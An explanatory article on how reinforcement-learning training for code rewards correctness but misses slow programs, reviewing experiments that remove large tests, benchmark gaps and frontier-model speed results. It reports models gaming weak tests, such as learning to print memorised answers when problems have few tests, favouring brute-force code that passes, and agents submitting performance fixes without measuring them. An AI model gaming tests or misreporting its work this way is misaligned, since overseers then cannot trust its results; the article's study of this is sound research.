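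A program that reaches a ten-second limit uses as much processor time as 100 programs that each finish in a tenth of a second. A developer who wants faster training therefore has a reason to drop the tests that slow programs fail.

Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer tests in training than in a benchmark, and they released versions averaging from 25 to 98 tests per problem. For each problem, a language model proposed about 20 commands to generate inputs of different sizes, from small to large. The smallest version runs each command once, so it can still include large inputs. The larger versions repeat the commands with different random numbers.

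A random draw of 20 tests, as in *Magistral*, is riskier. If a problem has 100 tests and only one is large enough to stop a slow program, that test is missing from 80% of draws. With two such tests, both are missing from about 64%.

Cleaning a test suite can remove large tests too. The *Magistral* team ran the solutions they had collected on every available test and discarded tests on which too few solutions agreed. This is a reasonable way to find faulty tests, but it may also discard a valid stress test if many of the collected solutions are slow and time out on its large input. Chambon and colleagues removed tests with too many timeouts from their collection, so they probably lost some hard but valid ones.

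### Why developers set generous time limits

Running time depends on what else the machine is doing. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on machines that were also handling the training work, and ranked their speed against a fixed set of human solutions. On average, a program's rank moved by 41.2 percentage points. A time limit only slightly above what a good program needs will therefore fail some good programs by accident.

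Python also makes time limits harder to apply because it usually runs more slowly than C++, the most common language in contests. Li, Choi and colleagues note that some harder problems can be solved within the time limit only in faster languages. A developer who applies the contest's limit to Python may reject a program that uses the right algorithm.

Tests that reject correct programs can make training less effective. When Chen and colleagues added problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, the model stopped improving at a lower level than it otherwise reached. They guess that it learned to abandon correct algorithms, which then hurt it on similar problems. The experiment did not vary time limits, but a limit that is too strict also rejects correct programs, so developers have some reason to be lenient.

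Tripling the time limit from four seconds to twelve raises the longest list the pair-counting program can handle from about 28,000 numbers to about 49,000, at the machine speed assumed earlier. The program would still far exceed the limit on a list of 200,000 numbers. When the slow algorithm is hundreds of times slower than the good one, a lack of large test inputs is therefore probably a bigger problem than a generous limit. A generous limit matters more when the slow program takes only three or four times as long as the good one.

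### Time limits in published training recipes

Three open recipes from 2025 show how differently developers handle this:

| Recipe | Tests used for each program | Time limit | Condition for full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | the 15 with the longest inputs | 6 to 12 seconds | pass all 15 |
| *Magistral* | 20 chosen at random | 4 seconds per test | pass all 20 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | all of them, including extreme inputs | a limit of unstated length | pass all |

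Luo, Tan and colleagues developed DeepCoder, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They first tried several popular collections of coding problems, including APPS, TACO and CodeContests, and found that some had flawed or missing tests. According to Together AI, a partner in the project, they then required at least five tests per problem, because with fewer the model learned to recognise common tests and print memorised answers. The details in the table come from *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary of the project.

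Choosing the longest inputs is a sensible way to save time while keeping the stress tests. But the choice is limited to the tests a problem already has, and DeepCoder took many of its problems from TACO, whose model-written inputs are short.

Chen and colleagues found that some incorrect solutions to problems in DeepCoder's training set passed all the selected tests but failed the official ones. When they mixed unfiltered problems from such sources into their own training data, accuracy on their evaluation problems suddenly dropped partway through training. They suspect that the model had learned either to ignore corner cases or to write brute-force programs. They did not separate the two explanations, so the drop cannot be attributed to slow code alone.

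*PaCoRe* (2026), a newer recipe, generates extra tests because open collections have too few. Its reward is the share of tests the code passes, so slow code can still earn most of it. *PaCoRe* reports that this works significantly better than an all-or-nothing reward, but Li, Liu and colleagues found no reliable gain.

### Why benchmarks miss slow code too

If the benchmark used to evaluate a model lets slow programs pass, as its training tests do, training can make the model's code slower without lowering its score. LiveCodeBench, which many of these studies use, has this weakness. Chambon and colleagues counted 10,125 tests across 287 problems, or about 35 each, and a typical test is only tens of characters long.

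Researchers took programs from several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and rescored them under different time limits. The version trained only for correctness solved 44.2% of problems with a ten-second limit and 42.0% with a two-second limit. With a limit of a tenth of a second, all the versions compared scored between 29.6% and 30.6%, including those trained to write faster code. But when the researchers compared total running times directly, the median passing program from one of the speed-trained versions was faster than its correctness-only counterpart in 68.5% of comparisons.

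Time limits hide differences in speed partly because the tests finish quickly. A delay of 53 milliseconds, which is realistic for a sandbox, would equal at least half the measured running time in 75.9% of LiveCodeBench runs. Chambon and colleagues also simulated two programs, one 20% slower than the other on average, on 35 short tests. With random delays added, even the best possible time limit identified the faster program only slightly more often than chance. Counting the tests on which each program was faster worked clearly better.

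LiveCodeBench can still catch very slow programs. Zheng and colleagues use it to count resource-limit failures, and the palindrome program described earlier timed out on it. A program that needs several minutes fails under either a two-second or a ten-second limit, which helps explain why the choice between them changes the scores so little. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding brute-force programs on problems that happen to have a large test, but poor at showing whether one correct program is somewhat faster than another.

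Suites based on real software projects miss slow code for a different reason. In SWE-bench, the best known, a model has to fix a reported issue, and the project's own tests check the fix. Developers write such tests mainly to catch changes in behaviour, and they keep them quick because they run them often. A fix that searches an entire table instead of using an index returns the same rows, so it passes. Ordinary projects also seldom state how large an input may be or how long a function may take, so there is no agreed point at which a fix becomes too slow.

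SWE-fficiency, a benchmark from 2025, directly measures speed in real projects. According to Chambon and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also from 2025, wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speedup. Each task is to make code faster, so the result does not show how often a model slows a program down while fixing an ordinary bug. Measuring that would require timing SWE-bench fixes on much larger inputs than those in the projects' own tests.

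## What happens when the large tests are taken away on purpose?

In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues published an experiment that isolates the effect of large tests. They trained copies of the same model on the same problems, changed only which tests counted towards the reward, and then judged every copy on one full set of tests.

### Six rewards from one set of tests

The training problems came from CodeContests+, in the version with about 25 tests per problem. For each run the researchers set a cap on input length. A program y earned the reward

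R_k(y) = 1 if y passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise.

They used k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the caps ranged from 100 to a million characters. A sixth run had no cap and counted every test.

In the pair-counting problem, if the list consists of five-digit numbers separated by spaces, a cap of 100 characters allows about 16 numbers and a cap of 100,000 allows about 16,600. At 100 million steps a second, a program that checks every pair needs about 1.4 seconds for the longest list under the 100,000 cap and more than two minutes for the longest under the million cap, so it would exceed a two-second limit only in the two strictest runs. Slower programs fail under lower caps. For example, one that tries every subset of the list can handle 16 numbers but not the 166 that fit under the 1,000 cap.

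Any program that passes under one cap also passes under every lower cap, because raising the cap only adds longer tests to those the reward already counts.

The larger of the two models has 32 billion parameters and is an early version of Code World Model, which Meta built for research on code. The smaller is Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on public collections of worked solutions. Both models had learned from examples but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so neither started with habits learned from a different reward.

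The 32B model trained in three settings, and the 7B model only in the simplest one:

- Pure reasoning: the model thinks in text and submits a program without running anything.
- Tool use: the model can make up to six calls to tools that run Python, including one that times a program on large inputs the model generates.
- Agentic coding: the model works in a sandboxed terminal for up to 72 turns and can run any command.

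The tool-use model did not reliably use the tools at first, so it needed preparatory training. In one stage of that training, a correct program earned the full reward only if the model had also stress-tested its work. Every tool-use run in the experiment therefore started from a model that could already time its own programs, including the runs in which only small tests then counted toward the reward.

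Zheng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and February 2025 for the evaluation. *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) lists 279 problems from that period, 175 from the Japanese contest site AtCoder and 104 from LeetCode. Of these, 123 count as hard. In the pure-reasoning setting, the model answered each problem ten times. Each attempt got one of four labels: correct, resource-limit failure, correctness failure, or format error, which means the sandbox could not parse the output.

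### Fewer timeouts, more wrong answers

The researchers repeated three of the pure-reasoning runs with three random seeds each. The table gives the 32B model's results after 6,000 training steps, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| | Trained on inputs up to 1,000 characters | Trained on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-limit failures, hard problems | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Correctness failures, hard problems | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |
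| pass@1, all problems | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |

Without the large tests, twice as many attempts at hard problems ran out of time or memory. About a quarter fewer gave a wrong answer or crashed. The share of problems solved did not change.

The last row includes easy and medium problems, which the model mostly solves. On hard problems alone, pass@1 was about 29% for the model trained on all tests. Strict training removed 8.6 points of resource-limit failures but added 11.5 points of correctness failures, a net increase of 2.9 points. If those 2.9 points had all come from correct answers, pass@1 on the whole benchmark should have dropped by about 1.3 points, since hard problems make up 44% of it, but it dropped by only 0.1. The remainder is more likely to be a change in format errors, or noise, given how much the 49.0% figure varied between seeds.

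The other settings showed the same pattern. For a later check, the researchers counted the 32B model's resource-limit failures under every cap:

| Longest input counted in training | 10² | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁶ | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reasoning | 153 | 167 | 157 | 158 | 124 | 104 |
| Tool use | 140 | 139 | 126 | 109 | 99 | 89 |
| Agentic coding | 139 | 131 | 114 | 89 | 80 | 69 |

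(The number of attempts per problem differed between settings, so the counts are comparable only within a row.)

From the first column to the last, the count falls by 32% in pure reasoning, 36% in tool use and 50% in agentic coding. In pure reasoning, it barely changes until the cap reaches a million characters, which is about where a program that checks every pair would start to fail. The counts in the other two rows fall more steadily. Perhaps being able to run its programs helps a model detect moderately slow ones and write some faster attempts, which even a slightly stricter reward can reinforce, but the experiment does not test this.

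After 400 steps of pure-reasoning training, the six runs still had nearly the same mix of failures. By step 3,600 they had spread out in order of their caps, and by step 6,400 they were further apart.

Zheng and colleagues compared the loosest and strictest models problem by problem, because the totals could not show whether wrong answers were appearing on the same problems where timeouts were disappearing. Where the loosest model had a resource-limit failure, the strictest had a correctness failure 43.7% of the time, so on many problems strict training replaced a resource-limit failure with a correctness failure.

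### Why the solve rate did not move

Surprisingly, the model trained on small tests scored just as well as the model trained on all tests, even though only the latter had been trained on the kind of tests used in the evaluation.

A model will fail the full test suite on a problem it can solve only by brute force. The brute-force program times out, and a guess at an efficient method probably prints a wrong answer. Strict training makes such guesses more common, so more of the failures are wrong answers and fewer are timeouts.

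Strict training also brings gains and losses that offset each other, so the average score can stay flat while many individual results change. It helps on problems that need an efficient algorithm. On problems where a slow program passes the evaluation tests, a model that has learned to avoid slow programs gives up an easy success. When the researchers blended the weights of a loosely and a strictly trained model in varying proportions, 47.2% of the problems in the hard set were solved by some blends but not by others.

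The loose reward may have an advantage too, because the model can still learn from problems on which every attempt fails the strict tests. Reinforcing brute-force attempts that pass the loose ones favours slow code, but it probably also favours reading the problem carefully and handling unusual inputs correctly, which help on every problem. The experiment does not separate this effect from the others.

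All of this happens only on problems near the limit of what the model can do. For the 32B model, the trade-off between correctness and speed appeared only on hard problems, while for the 7B model it appeared on medium ones too. On easier problems, the model can be correct without being slow, so the two rewards are the same for nearly every attempt. If the model cannot write even a correct brute-force program, both rewards are zero.

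The label "hard" is therefore relative. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) took problems only from AtCoder's beginner contests, left out those rated above 500 points, and started its hard category at 400. A much stronger model might show no trade-off on these problems but the same trade-off on olympiad problems that the benchmark does not contain.

### An ordinary collection with the same effect

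Zheng and colleagues got the idea for the experiment by accident. While preparing the tool-use model, they trained models on CodeContests and on CodeContests+. The overall pass rates were similar, but the model trained on CodeContests+ had fewer timeouts and more wrong answers.

CodeContests has about 101 tests per problem, four times as many as the version of CodeContests+ used in these experiments. Yet on hard LiveCodeBench problems, resource-limit failures were 28.9% after training on CodeContests, compared with 15.8% after training on CodeContests+. The extra tests in CodeContests did not help because so few of them are large.

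This comparison is messier than the one with caps, where every run draws on the same tests. Many of the generated tests in CodeContests are invalid, and the two collections do not contain quite the same problems. Either of these could change what a model learns.

In the accidental comparison, the effect appeared even though nobody had weakened the tests on purpose. Replacing CodeContests+ with CodeContests multiplied resource-limit failures by 1.8, and capping inputs at 1,000 characters multiplied them by 2.0. A developer who chose the best-known public collection for training would have unintentionally recreated roughly the loose condition.

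Wang and colleagues, who built CodeContests+, had also trained a 32B model on each collection, using the same problems, and reported a clear advantage for theirs. The two groups used different training set-ups, which may explain why the later work found similar pass rates. Better tests can also help in ways unrelated to speed, for example by no longer rejecting correct programs.

### Running the slow programs for longer

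The apparent trade-off between speed and correctness might be partly an effect of how failures are labelled, because a timeout can hide a wrong answer. If both models wrote equally buggy code but one wrote slower code, the bugs in the slower code would show up as timeouts instead of wrong answers.

To check this, Zheng and colleagues took every submission labelled as a resource-limit failure and reran it with 100 times the time budget. They do not state the original limit. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which also uses LiveCodeBench, allows six seconds per test. If the original limit was the same, the reruns would allow ten minutes per test. The ranges below cover all six caps.

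| Result of the longer run | Pure reasoning | Tool use | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 31–40% | 16–36% | 26–32% |
| Wrong answer | 1–5% | 3–11% | 3–6% |
| Out of memory | 5–9% | 7–14% | 6–13% |
| Still running | 43–54% | 42–68% | 49–61% |
| Other | 2–8% | 1–6% | 1–7% |

Between a sixth and two fifths of the "slow" programs were fully correct. Few were shown to be wrong, but about half were still running when the extra time ended.

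The longer run left some programs undecided, including those that ran out of memory. For each of these, the researchers asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet whether the logic was correct but naive or contained a bug. They took a majority vote over several answers and reviewed disagreements by hand. After both stages, 5% to 32% of the original resource-limit failures counted as correctness failures, depending on the setting and the cap.

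The trade-off remains after this correction. In pure reasoning, 16.2% of the resource-limit failures changed label for the model trained on inputs up to 1,000 characters, and 20.2% for the model trained on all tests. Applying those shares to the averages over three seeds gives rough corrected rates of 14.5% and 6.9% for resource-limit failures, and 40.3% and 50.8% for correctness failures. The model trained on shorter inputs still has about twice as many slow programs and clearly fewer wrong ones.

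More than half of the decisions depend on how a language model read programs that never finished, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. In all three settings, the model trained on every test had the largest share of bugs hidden behind its timeouts, at 20% to 32%. This seems plausible because strict training discourages plain brute force, so the slow programs that remain should more often be failed attempts at something cleverer.

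The longer runs also revealed memory failures that had originally been labeled as timeouts. Some programs build an enormous lookup table or store an entire search tree. They would eventually exceed the memory limit, but the time limit stops them first. With more time, 5% to 14% of the timed-out submissions crashed this way. The number of timeouts therefore overstates the number of slow but usable programs.

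### Falling Bars, and what the evaluation missed

In the falling bars example, the loosely trained model succeeded in all five attempts and the strictly trained one failed in all five. Both models had Python tools and had trained for 3,600 steps, but the loosely trained model's rewards came only from inputs of up to 100 characters.

The grid can have up to 200,000 rows, 200,000 columns and 200,000 bars. At each time step the bars take turns in numerical order, and a bar moves down one row if every cell directly below it is free. The program must print each bar's row after 10^100 steps, by which time every bar has stopped. In the sample, four bars on a four-by-four grid end in rows 2, 4, 3 and 4.

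Both models began by going through the bars once, from the highest number to the lowest, and dropping each one onto those already placed. This gives the wrong answer, 2, 3, 4, 4, because the program drops bar 3 to the bottom first and then stacks bar 2 on top of it, even though bar 2 starts below bar 3.

The loosely trained model tried several repairs, one of which made the output worse. On its fifth tool call it switched to the row-by-row simulation and got the correct output. It used its last call to try the simulation on 200,000 random bars, but the program crashed because some bars overlapped, and the model submitted the simulation without finding out how slow it was.

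The strictly trained model wrote a more sophisticated version of the single pass using a segment tree, a data structure that quickly finds the lowest value in a range of columns. When the output was wrong, it switched to a plain array but kept the order of the bars. It used its remaining calls to alternate between two wrong versions, then submitted one of them.

The strictly trained model had chosen a suitable data structure, and its program needed only a different sorting rule to be both fast and correct. Bars cannot pass through each other, so each bar can only land on bars that started below it. If the program processes the bars by starting row, lowest first, the single pass gives 2, 4, 3, 4, and a segment tree makes it fast enough for the largest grids.

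The simulation is too slow to solve the problem as stated. With one bar 200,000 cells wide in the top row of a grid with 200,000 rows, the program checks every cell below the bar, moves it down one row and repeats, which adds up to about 40 billion checks. That would take nearly seven minutes at 100 million checks a second, and Python is slower than that. All five attempts passed, so the evaluation cannot have included an input like this. If it had, the simulation would have timed out and neither model would have solved the problem.

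This weakens the claim that the solve rate stays level. A gap in the evaluation tests helps the model that writes more brute-force code, which is the loosely trained one. With complete tests, its score would probably fall by more than the other model's and the difference in resource-limit failures would probably grow, but one problem isn't enough to estimate by how much.

There are other signs that LiveCodeBench lets bad programs through. Jain and colleagues could use AtCoder's own hidden tests, but for LeetCode they had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate inputs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that LeetCode's own judge found errors in 20% of the submitted medium-problem solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench, and in 40% of the hard-problem ones. These errors may include both timeouts and wrong answers.

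Falling Bars uses AtCoder's input format, so its tests should be the official ones, which makes the five passes harder to explain. The benchmark may include only part of AtCoder's suite, but official tests can also have gaps. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an AI judge called Arbiter that searches for inputs on which a submission fails. Arbiter examined a program that had scored 100 on the official tests for a USA Computing Olympiad problem about variants of rock, paper, scissors. The program did the difficult part of the count efficiently and then ran a poorly written clean-up loop. On an input Arbiter generated, where every game is a tie and the answer is zero, the loop needed 40 billion steps.

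### The palindrome that no time limit would save

In the other case study, the task is to find the largest n-digit palindrome divisible by k. The loosely trained model fell back on a brute-force program that more time would not have helped, and submitted it even after seeing it time out.

If k is 5, the palindrome must end in 5, so it must also begin with 5. The program would have to count the palindrome's first 50,000 digits down from 999… to 599…, which takes about 4 × 10^49,999 steps. The logic is correct, but the program would never finish in practice on such an input. In the check with 100 times the budget, a program like this is still running when the budget runs out.

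The strictly trained model found a method that avoids the search. A program needs only the remainder to test whether a number is divisible by k, and because k is at most 9, there are at most nine possible remainders. The program goes backwards through the first half of the palindrome and records which remainders the rest of the digits can still produce. Then it goes forwards and picks, at each position, the largest digit that still allows a final remainder of zero. For 100,000 digits, this takes a few million steps.

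Zheng and colleagues conclude that each model was quicker to abandon a failing approach when switching to the kind of solution its reward had favoured, which was simulation for one and a better algorithm for the other. They attribute the loosely trained model's choice on the palindrome problem partly to running out of tool calls, but in the transcript they print, the model had used only three of its six calls when it submitted.

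The transcripts fit the overall statistics, but they are weak evidence by themselves. The researchers chose both problems because the two models did differently on them. On the palindrome problem, the strictly trained model passed once in five attempts, timed out three times and gave one wrong answer, so it usually wrote slow code too. A difference of one success in five could easily be luck.

### How well input length measures difficulty

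The palindrome problem also suggests that a cap of 100 characters is a weak way to remove demanding inputs, because some of them are short. The problem's most demanding input is a pair of numbers such as 100000 and 9, which takes eight characters. The input with one wide falling bar takes about 26, so it also stays under the cap.

The loosest reward therefore still included some stress tests, for training problems whose inputs are short but demanding, so the model trained on it at least occasionally lost reward for slow code. Training on a suite with no effective check on speed could have a larger effect than this experiment did.

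Input length can also overstate how demanding a test is, because large numbers take up space without giving a program more work. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reproduces 16 tests that another system generated for an AtCoder problem. Some of the values reach a billion, but no list has more than five items, and the tests fail to catch programs that exceed the time limit. Zheng and colleagues call input length a coarse proxy but argue that it is good enough, since the runs line up in the order of their caps. Their argument is reasonable support for the direction of the effect, but weaker support for its size.

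A cap also reduces the number of tests, which leaves fewer chances to catch a wrong answer. If having fewer tests explained the results, the loosely trained models should have had more correctness failures. They had fewer, so the true effect of removing large inputs may be somewhat stronger than it looks.

The repeated seeds cover only pure reasoning and only three of the six rewards, because the runs take so much compute. The six 32B runs in that setting took about 68,000 GPU-hours. For tool use and agentic coding, the evidence is instead that separate runs fell into nearly the same order. The standard deviations reflect only the randomness of training, not the uncertainty from using 123 particular hard problems.

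All the tasks are contest problems, which state the largest possible input and come with tests that researchers can sort by size. Repeating the experiment on ordinary software would require another scale from loose to strict, such as how thorough a project's tests are or how much slowdown they allow. The agentic setting does not fill this gap, because its models had a terminal and 72 turns but still solved the same kind of self-contained puzzle, with no existing code to maintain and no users whose data might grow.

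## What does other evidence say about training on correctness alone?

Zheng and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training tests. Most of the other evidence comes from studies that had a different purpose, usually to show that rewarding speed works, and used correctness-only training as a baseline. If a model's correct programs are slower after training than before, training probably made them slower. But if they are slower only than programs written by experts or by a model rewarded for speed, training may have improved the model's correctness without making its programs faster.

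### Asking for speed and rewarding correctness

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the benchmark PerfCodeBench. Its systems programming tasks include decoding packed data, filtering tables and adding up numbers in parallel. Each task provides a working but unoptimised program, the baseline, which the model must rewrite to run as fast as possible without breaking it. Each task also has a faster version written by a human expert, which is not included in the prompt.

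One copy of the model trained with a reward for correctness alone, and another with a reward for both correctness and speed. Both copies trained on 1,413 tasks and were evaluated on 306 tasks of other kinds. The percentages below are shares of the solved tasks.

| | Before training | Correctness-only reward | Speed-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 306 | 34 | 153 | 167 |
| No faster than the baseline | 9 (26.5%) | 56 (36.6%) | 25 (15.0%) |
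| At least as fast as the expert | 17 (50.0%) | 50 (32.7%) | 79 (47.3%) |
| Average share of the gap between baseline and expert closed | 73% | 58% | 71% |

After correctness-only training, the model's correct programs did worse on every measure of speed. But the untrained model solved only 11.1% of the tasks and the trained one solved 50.0%, so the two columns cover mostly different problems.

Suppose the trained model still solved all 34 of the original tasks and was slow on the same nine. The other 47 slow programs would then come from the 119 newly solved tasks (39.5%). The overall share of slow programs would rise to 36.6% even though the model had not become slower on any task. This would happen if the baseline were harder to beat on the new tasks.

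The figure for the untrained model is also imprecise. Nine of 34 programs were slow, which gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 43%. That range includes the 36.6% measured after training.

Comparing the two models only on tasks both solved would avoid the first problem. Jing and colleagues do this on a second benchmark, EffiBench-X, but only for models whose reward included speed. Their results are therefore compatible with correctness-only training having made the model's code slower, but they don't establish that it did.

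The two trained models are easier to compare because they solved similar numbers of tasks, including 133 of the same ones. The published counts imply that the speed-aware model alone beat the baseline on at least 24 of those 133 tasks, while the other model alone did so on at most 13.

Any lead over the baseline counts as a win, so some of these wins mean little. The speed-aware model beat the baseline on 142 tasks, but on 27 of them its program was less than 5% faster. Eighteen of the 142 wins came from one family of tasks, looking up values in sorted intervals, where the model saved only about 1% of the running time on average. Small timing differences could easily decide such cases. They have less effect on the average share of the gap closed, and the speed-aware model still leads on that measure, 71% to 58%.

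The speed-aware reward also gives failed programs some credit depending on how far they get, so the two rewards differ in more than speed. When this credit was removed, 21.5% of correct programs were no faster than the baseline, still well below the 36.6% under the correctness-only reward. Each reward was tested in only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the comparison is reasonable evidence that a model rewarded only for correctness writes slower code than it could have learned to write.

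On PerfCodeBench, a model can also earn a correctness-only reward unusually easily, by returning the baseline with little or no change. Any real optimisation risks a bug and earns nothing extra, so this reward should push the model strongly towards slow code. Even so, 87 of the 153 correct programs closed at least 80% of the gap to the expert, so the model had not fallen back on copying the baseline.

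### How correct programs compare with human ones

Thousands of people have already solved contest problems, so their solutions provide another way to judge a program's speed. Chambon and colleagues ranked each correct program by speed among human solutions to the same problem. The table shows the percentage of attempts that met each requirement after 10,000 steps of training on correctness alone with the original tests.

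| Model | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% | Correct and in the fastest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| CWM 32B | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 3.3% |

(CWM is Code World Model, an early version of which Zheng and colleagues used.)

Most of the drop from the first column to the second would occur even if a model's correct programs were exactly as fast as typical human ones, because only half of them would be in the faster half. For the 7B model, that would be 21.8% of attempts, and the actual figure is 18.0%.

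The three models' correct programs are somewhat slower than the typical human solution, and the difference is clearer among the fastest solutions. Only 17% to 20% of the models' correct programs reach the fastest 30% of human solutions, and only about 4% to 5% reach the fastest 10%.

The human solutions are a demanding comparison group because contest judges had already accepted them. The models' programs, however, count as correct in the first column even if they time out on the large tests, so some of those counted as correct could be brute-force programs that a contest would reject.

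The larger Qwen model solves 11 points more than the smaller one, but its correct programs are no faster by this measure, with 39% in the faster half compared with 41% for the smaller model.

This is evidence that speed lags behind correctness. It doesn't show that training made the programs slower, because the table has no row for the models before reinforcement learning. Chambon and colleagues do compare step 1,000 with step 10,000. They skip the earlier steps because the model mostly spends them learning the format for its reasoning. In the runs where the model mainly learned correctness, the gains carried over only partly to the stricter speed requirements. This suggests that fast correct programs also became more common, but more slowly than correct programs overall.

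The researchers also added extra correctness tests and large tests while keeping the pass-or-fail reward. If the weak original tests had caused the whole lag, these additions should have removed it. The share of correct programs in the faster half rose from 41% to 44% for the 7B model, from 39% to 48% for Qwen 32B and from 44% to 50% for CWM. The extra correctness tests alone produced the same rise for CWM, so the large tests seem to have added nothing for that model.

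Better tests therefore brought the larger models close to the human median, but did less to produce very fast programs. With the large tests included, only 7% of correct programs from either 32B model reached the fastest 10%. This shortage is to be expected even with good tests, because a pass-or-fail reward is no higher for a program that beats the time limit by a wide margin.

### The sudden drop in accuracy

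Brute-force programs are unlikely to fully explain the sudden fall in accuracy that Chen and colleagues saw after adding weakly tested problems. When Zheng and colleagues removed large tests, the mix of failures shifted over thousands of steps and the share of problems solved barely changed. A sudden fall fits better with a model that has learned to pass the tests without solving the problems, for example by memorising answers, as DeepCoder's developers saw when problems had too few tests. The added problems were also unfiltered, so they could have had other faults, and a training run can deteriorate for reasons unrelated to its tests.

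Chen and colleagues suspected two causes of the drop in performance, brute-force solutions and neglected corner cases. They could have told these apart by counting how many of the failed programs timed out and how many gave wrong answers, before and after the drop. A jump in timeouts would have pointed to brute force. Without those counts, the experiment is evidence only that weak tests can damage a model.

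### Do frontier models show the gap?

The newest results suggest that most strong models still show a gap between correctness and speed, but that the gap has become small in the best models, at least when the prompt asks for speed. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents in November 2026 on 32 programs from scientific computing, including simulations of molecules and of air flowing around a wing. Each agent had eight hours to make a working program faster. It could run a public test any number of times, and a hidden test on other inputs determined its score.

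Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, but only 346 of these were at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. So roughly a quarter of the correct programs brought little or no gain. Nearly all of those came from the lower-ranked agents, as four examples show:

| Model | Correct, out of 32 | At least 1.25 times as fast | At least twice as fast | Average running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 32 | 23 | 67.4% |
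| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 | 27 | 22 | 59.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 28 | 22 | 13 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 32 | 24 | 8 | 37.9% |

(A failed task counts as no time saved. Three of the four failures for Opus 5.5 happened because its provider's safety system stopped the run.)

GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on every task but saved less time than Kimi K3, which failed four. Ranking the two by correctness alone would put GPT-6.1 Terra first, which is the wrong order for anyone who wants speed. Liu and colleagues measure improvement over the original program, not how close the result is to the fastest possible one, so even Sonnet 5.5's programs may be much slower than they could be.

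*DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for 16 slightly older models on 1,000 data-science tasks drawn from Stack Overflow questions. In each task, the model writes a short function from a description, which is closer to everyday use than improving a given slow program. The speed score places each correct program on a logarithmic scale from 0 (the slowest known solution) to 100 (the fastest).

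GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks, 66.9%, and scored 71.7 for speed on those. The reference solutions, which people had written or checked, scored 86.6. On a task with a typical spread of running times, where the slowest solution takes 14.5 times as long as the fastest, a GPT-5.4 solution with that score would take about one and a half times as long as the reference.

Kimi-K2.5 had the best speed score, 73.6, but solved only 40.2% of the tasks. Each model's speed score covers only the tasks it solved, so Kimi-K2.5 may have scored highest because the tasks it solved were easier. The comparison of Qwen3-32B before and after training has the same problem.

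On PerfCodeBench, other models also wrote correct but slow code, though less often than the correctness-only Qwen model. Jing and colleagues found that between 13% and 19% of the correct programs from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were no faster than the baseline. These models matched or beat the expert on 61% to 76% of the tasks they solved, compared with 33% for the correctness-only model.

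Chambon and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Sonnet achieves 4.1% of expert speedup. They cite *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 498 cases in which a developer had made a popular Python library faster. An agent receives the library as it was before the change and a program that runs slowly on it. If the expert made that program five times as fast and the agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 1.2/5 = 0.24.

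Although the average score was only 4.1%, 33% of the model's patches were both correct and faster than the expert's. The average doesn't describe a typical patch because Ma and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the worst scores. Suppose an agent equals the expert on nine tasks but doesn't speed up the program at all on a tenth, where the expert made it 1,000 times as fast. The tenth task scores 0.001, and the harmonic mean of all ten is 10/(9 + 1,000), or about 1%. The largest expert speedup in the collection is about 249,000-fold.

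A later version of the paper sets a minimum score for each task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet now scores 11.6%, though its shares of correct patches and of patches that beat the expert's are unchanged. Claude 4.5 Opus has the highest score in that version, at 22.5%. LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *SWE-fficiency*, lists MiniMax M3 at 34.8% as of June 2026. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the tasks, so the gap is now better described as a failure to find the largest speedups than as a general inability to write fast code.

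Agents also submit speed improvements to real projects, often without measuring them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,259 such fixes and finds that only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. When the researchers reran 30 fixes that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

### Why a speed gap does not reveal its cause

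These benchmarks can't show that missing time checks caused the gap, because they test finished models and there is no copy of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 trained on different tests to compare them with. Developers rarely publish enough detail to make up for the missing comparison. Chen and colleagues complain that accounts of frontier models often leave out how developers chose the training data. Developers may have trained some of these models with strict time limits, or even with rewards for speed.

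A gap would probably exist even with perfect tests, because making code fast is a separate skill. On SWE-fficiency, over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited, which suggests that the agents often failed to find the real bottleneck. Liu and colleagues found that one change to a physics program made it only 1.01 times as fast by itself but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. An agent that tried only this change would have had little reason to keep it.

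Much of the slowness also has little to do with the brute-force algorithms that large contest tests are meant to catch. Gong and colleagues attribute 79.1% of the inefficiency they found to causes other than the choice of algorithm. For example, the Python library pandas has a built-in way to compute a running maximum within each group of rows. Calling a small Python function on each group gives the same result but takes about ten times as long. Models tend to use such general-purpose patterns, which they could have learned from ordinary human code before reinforcement learning.

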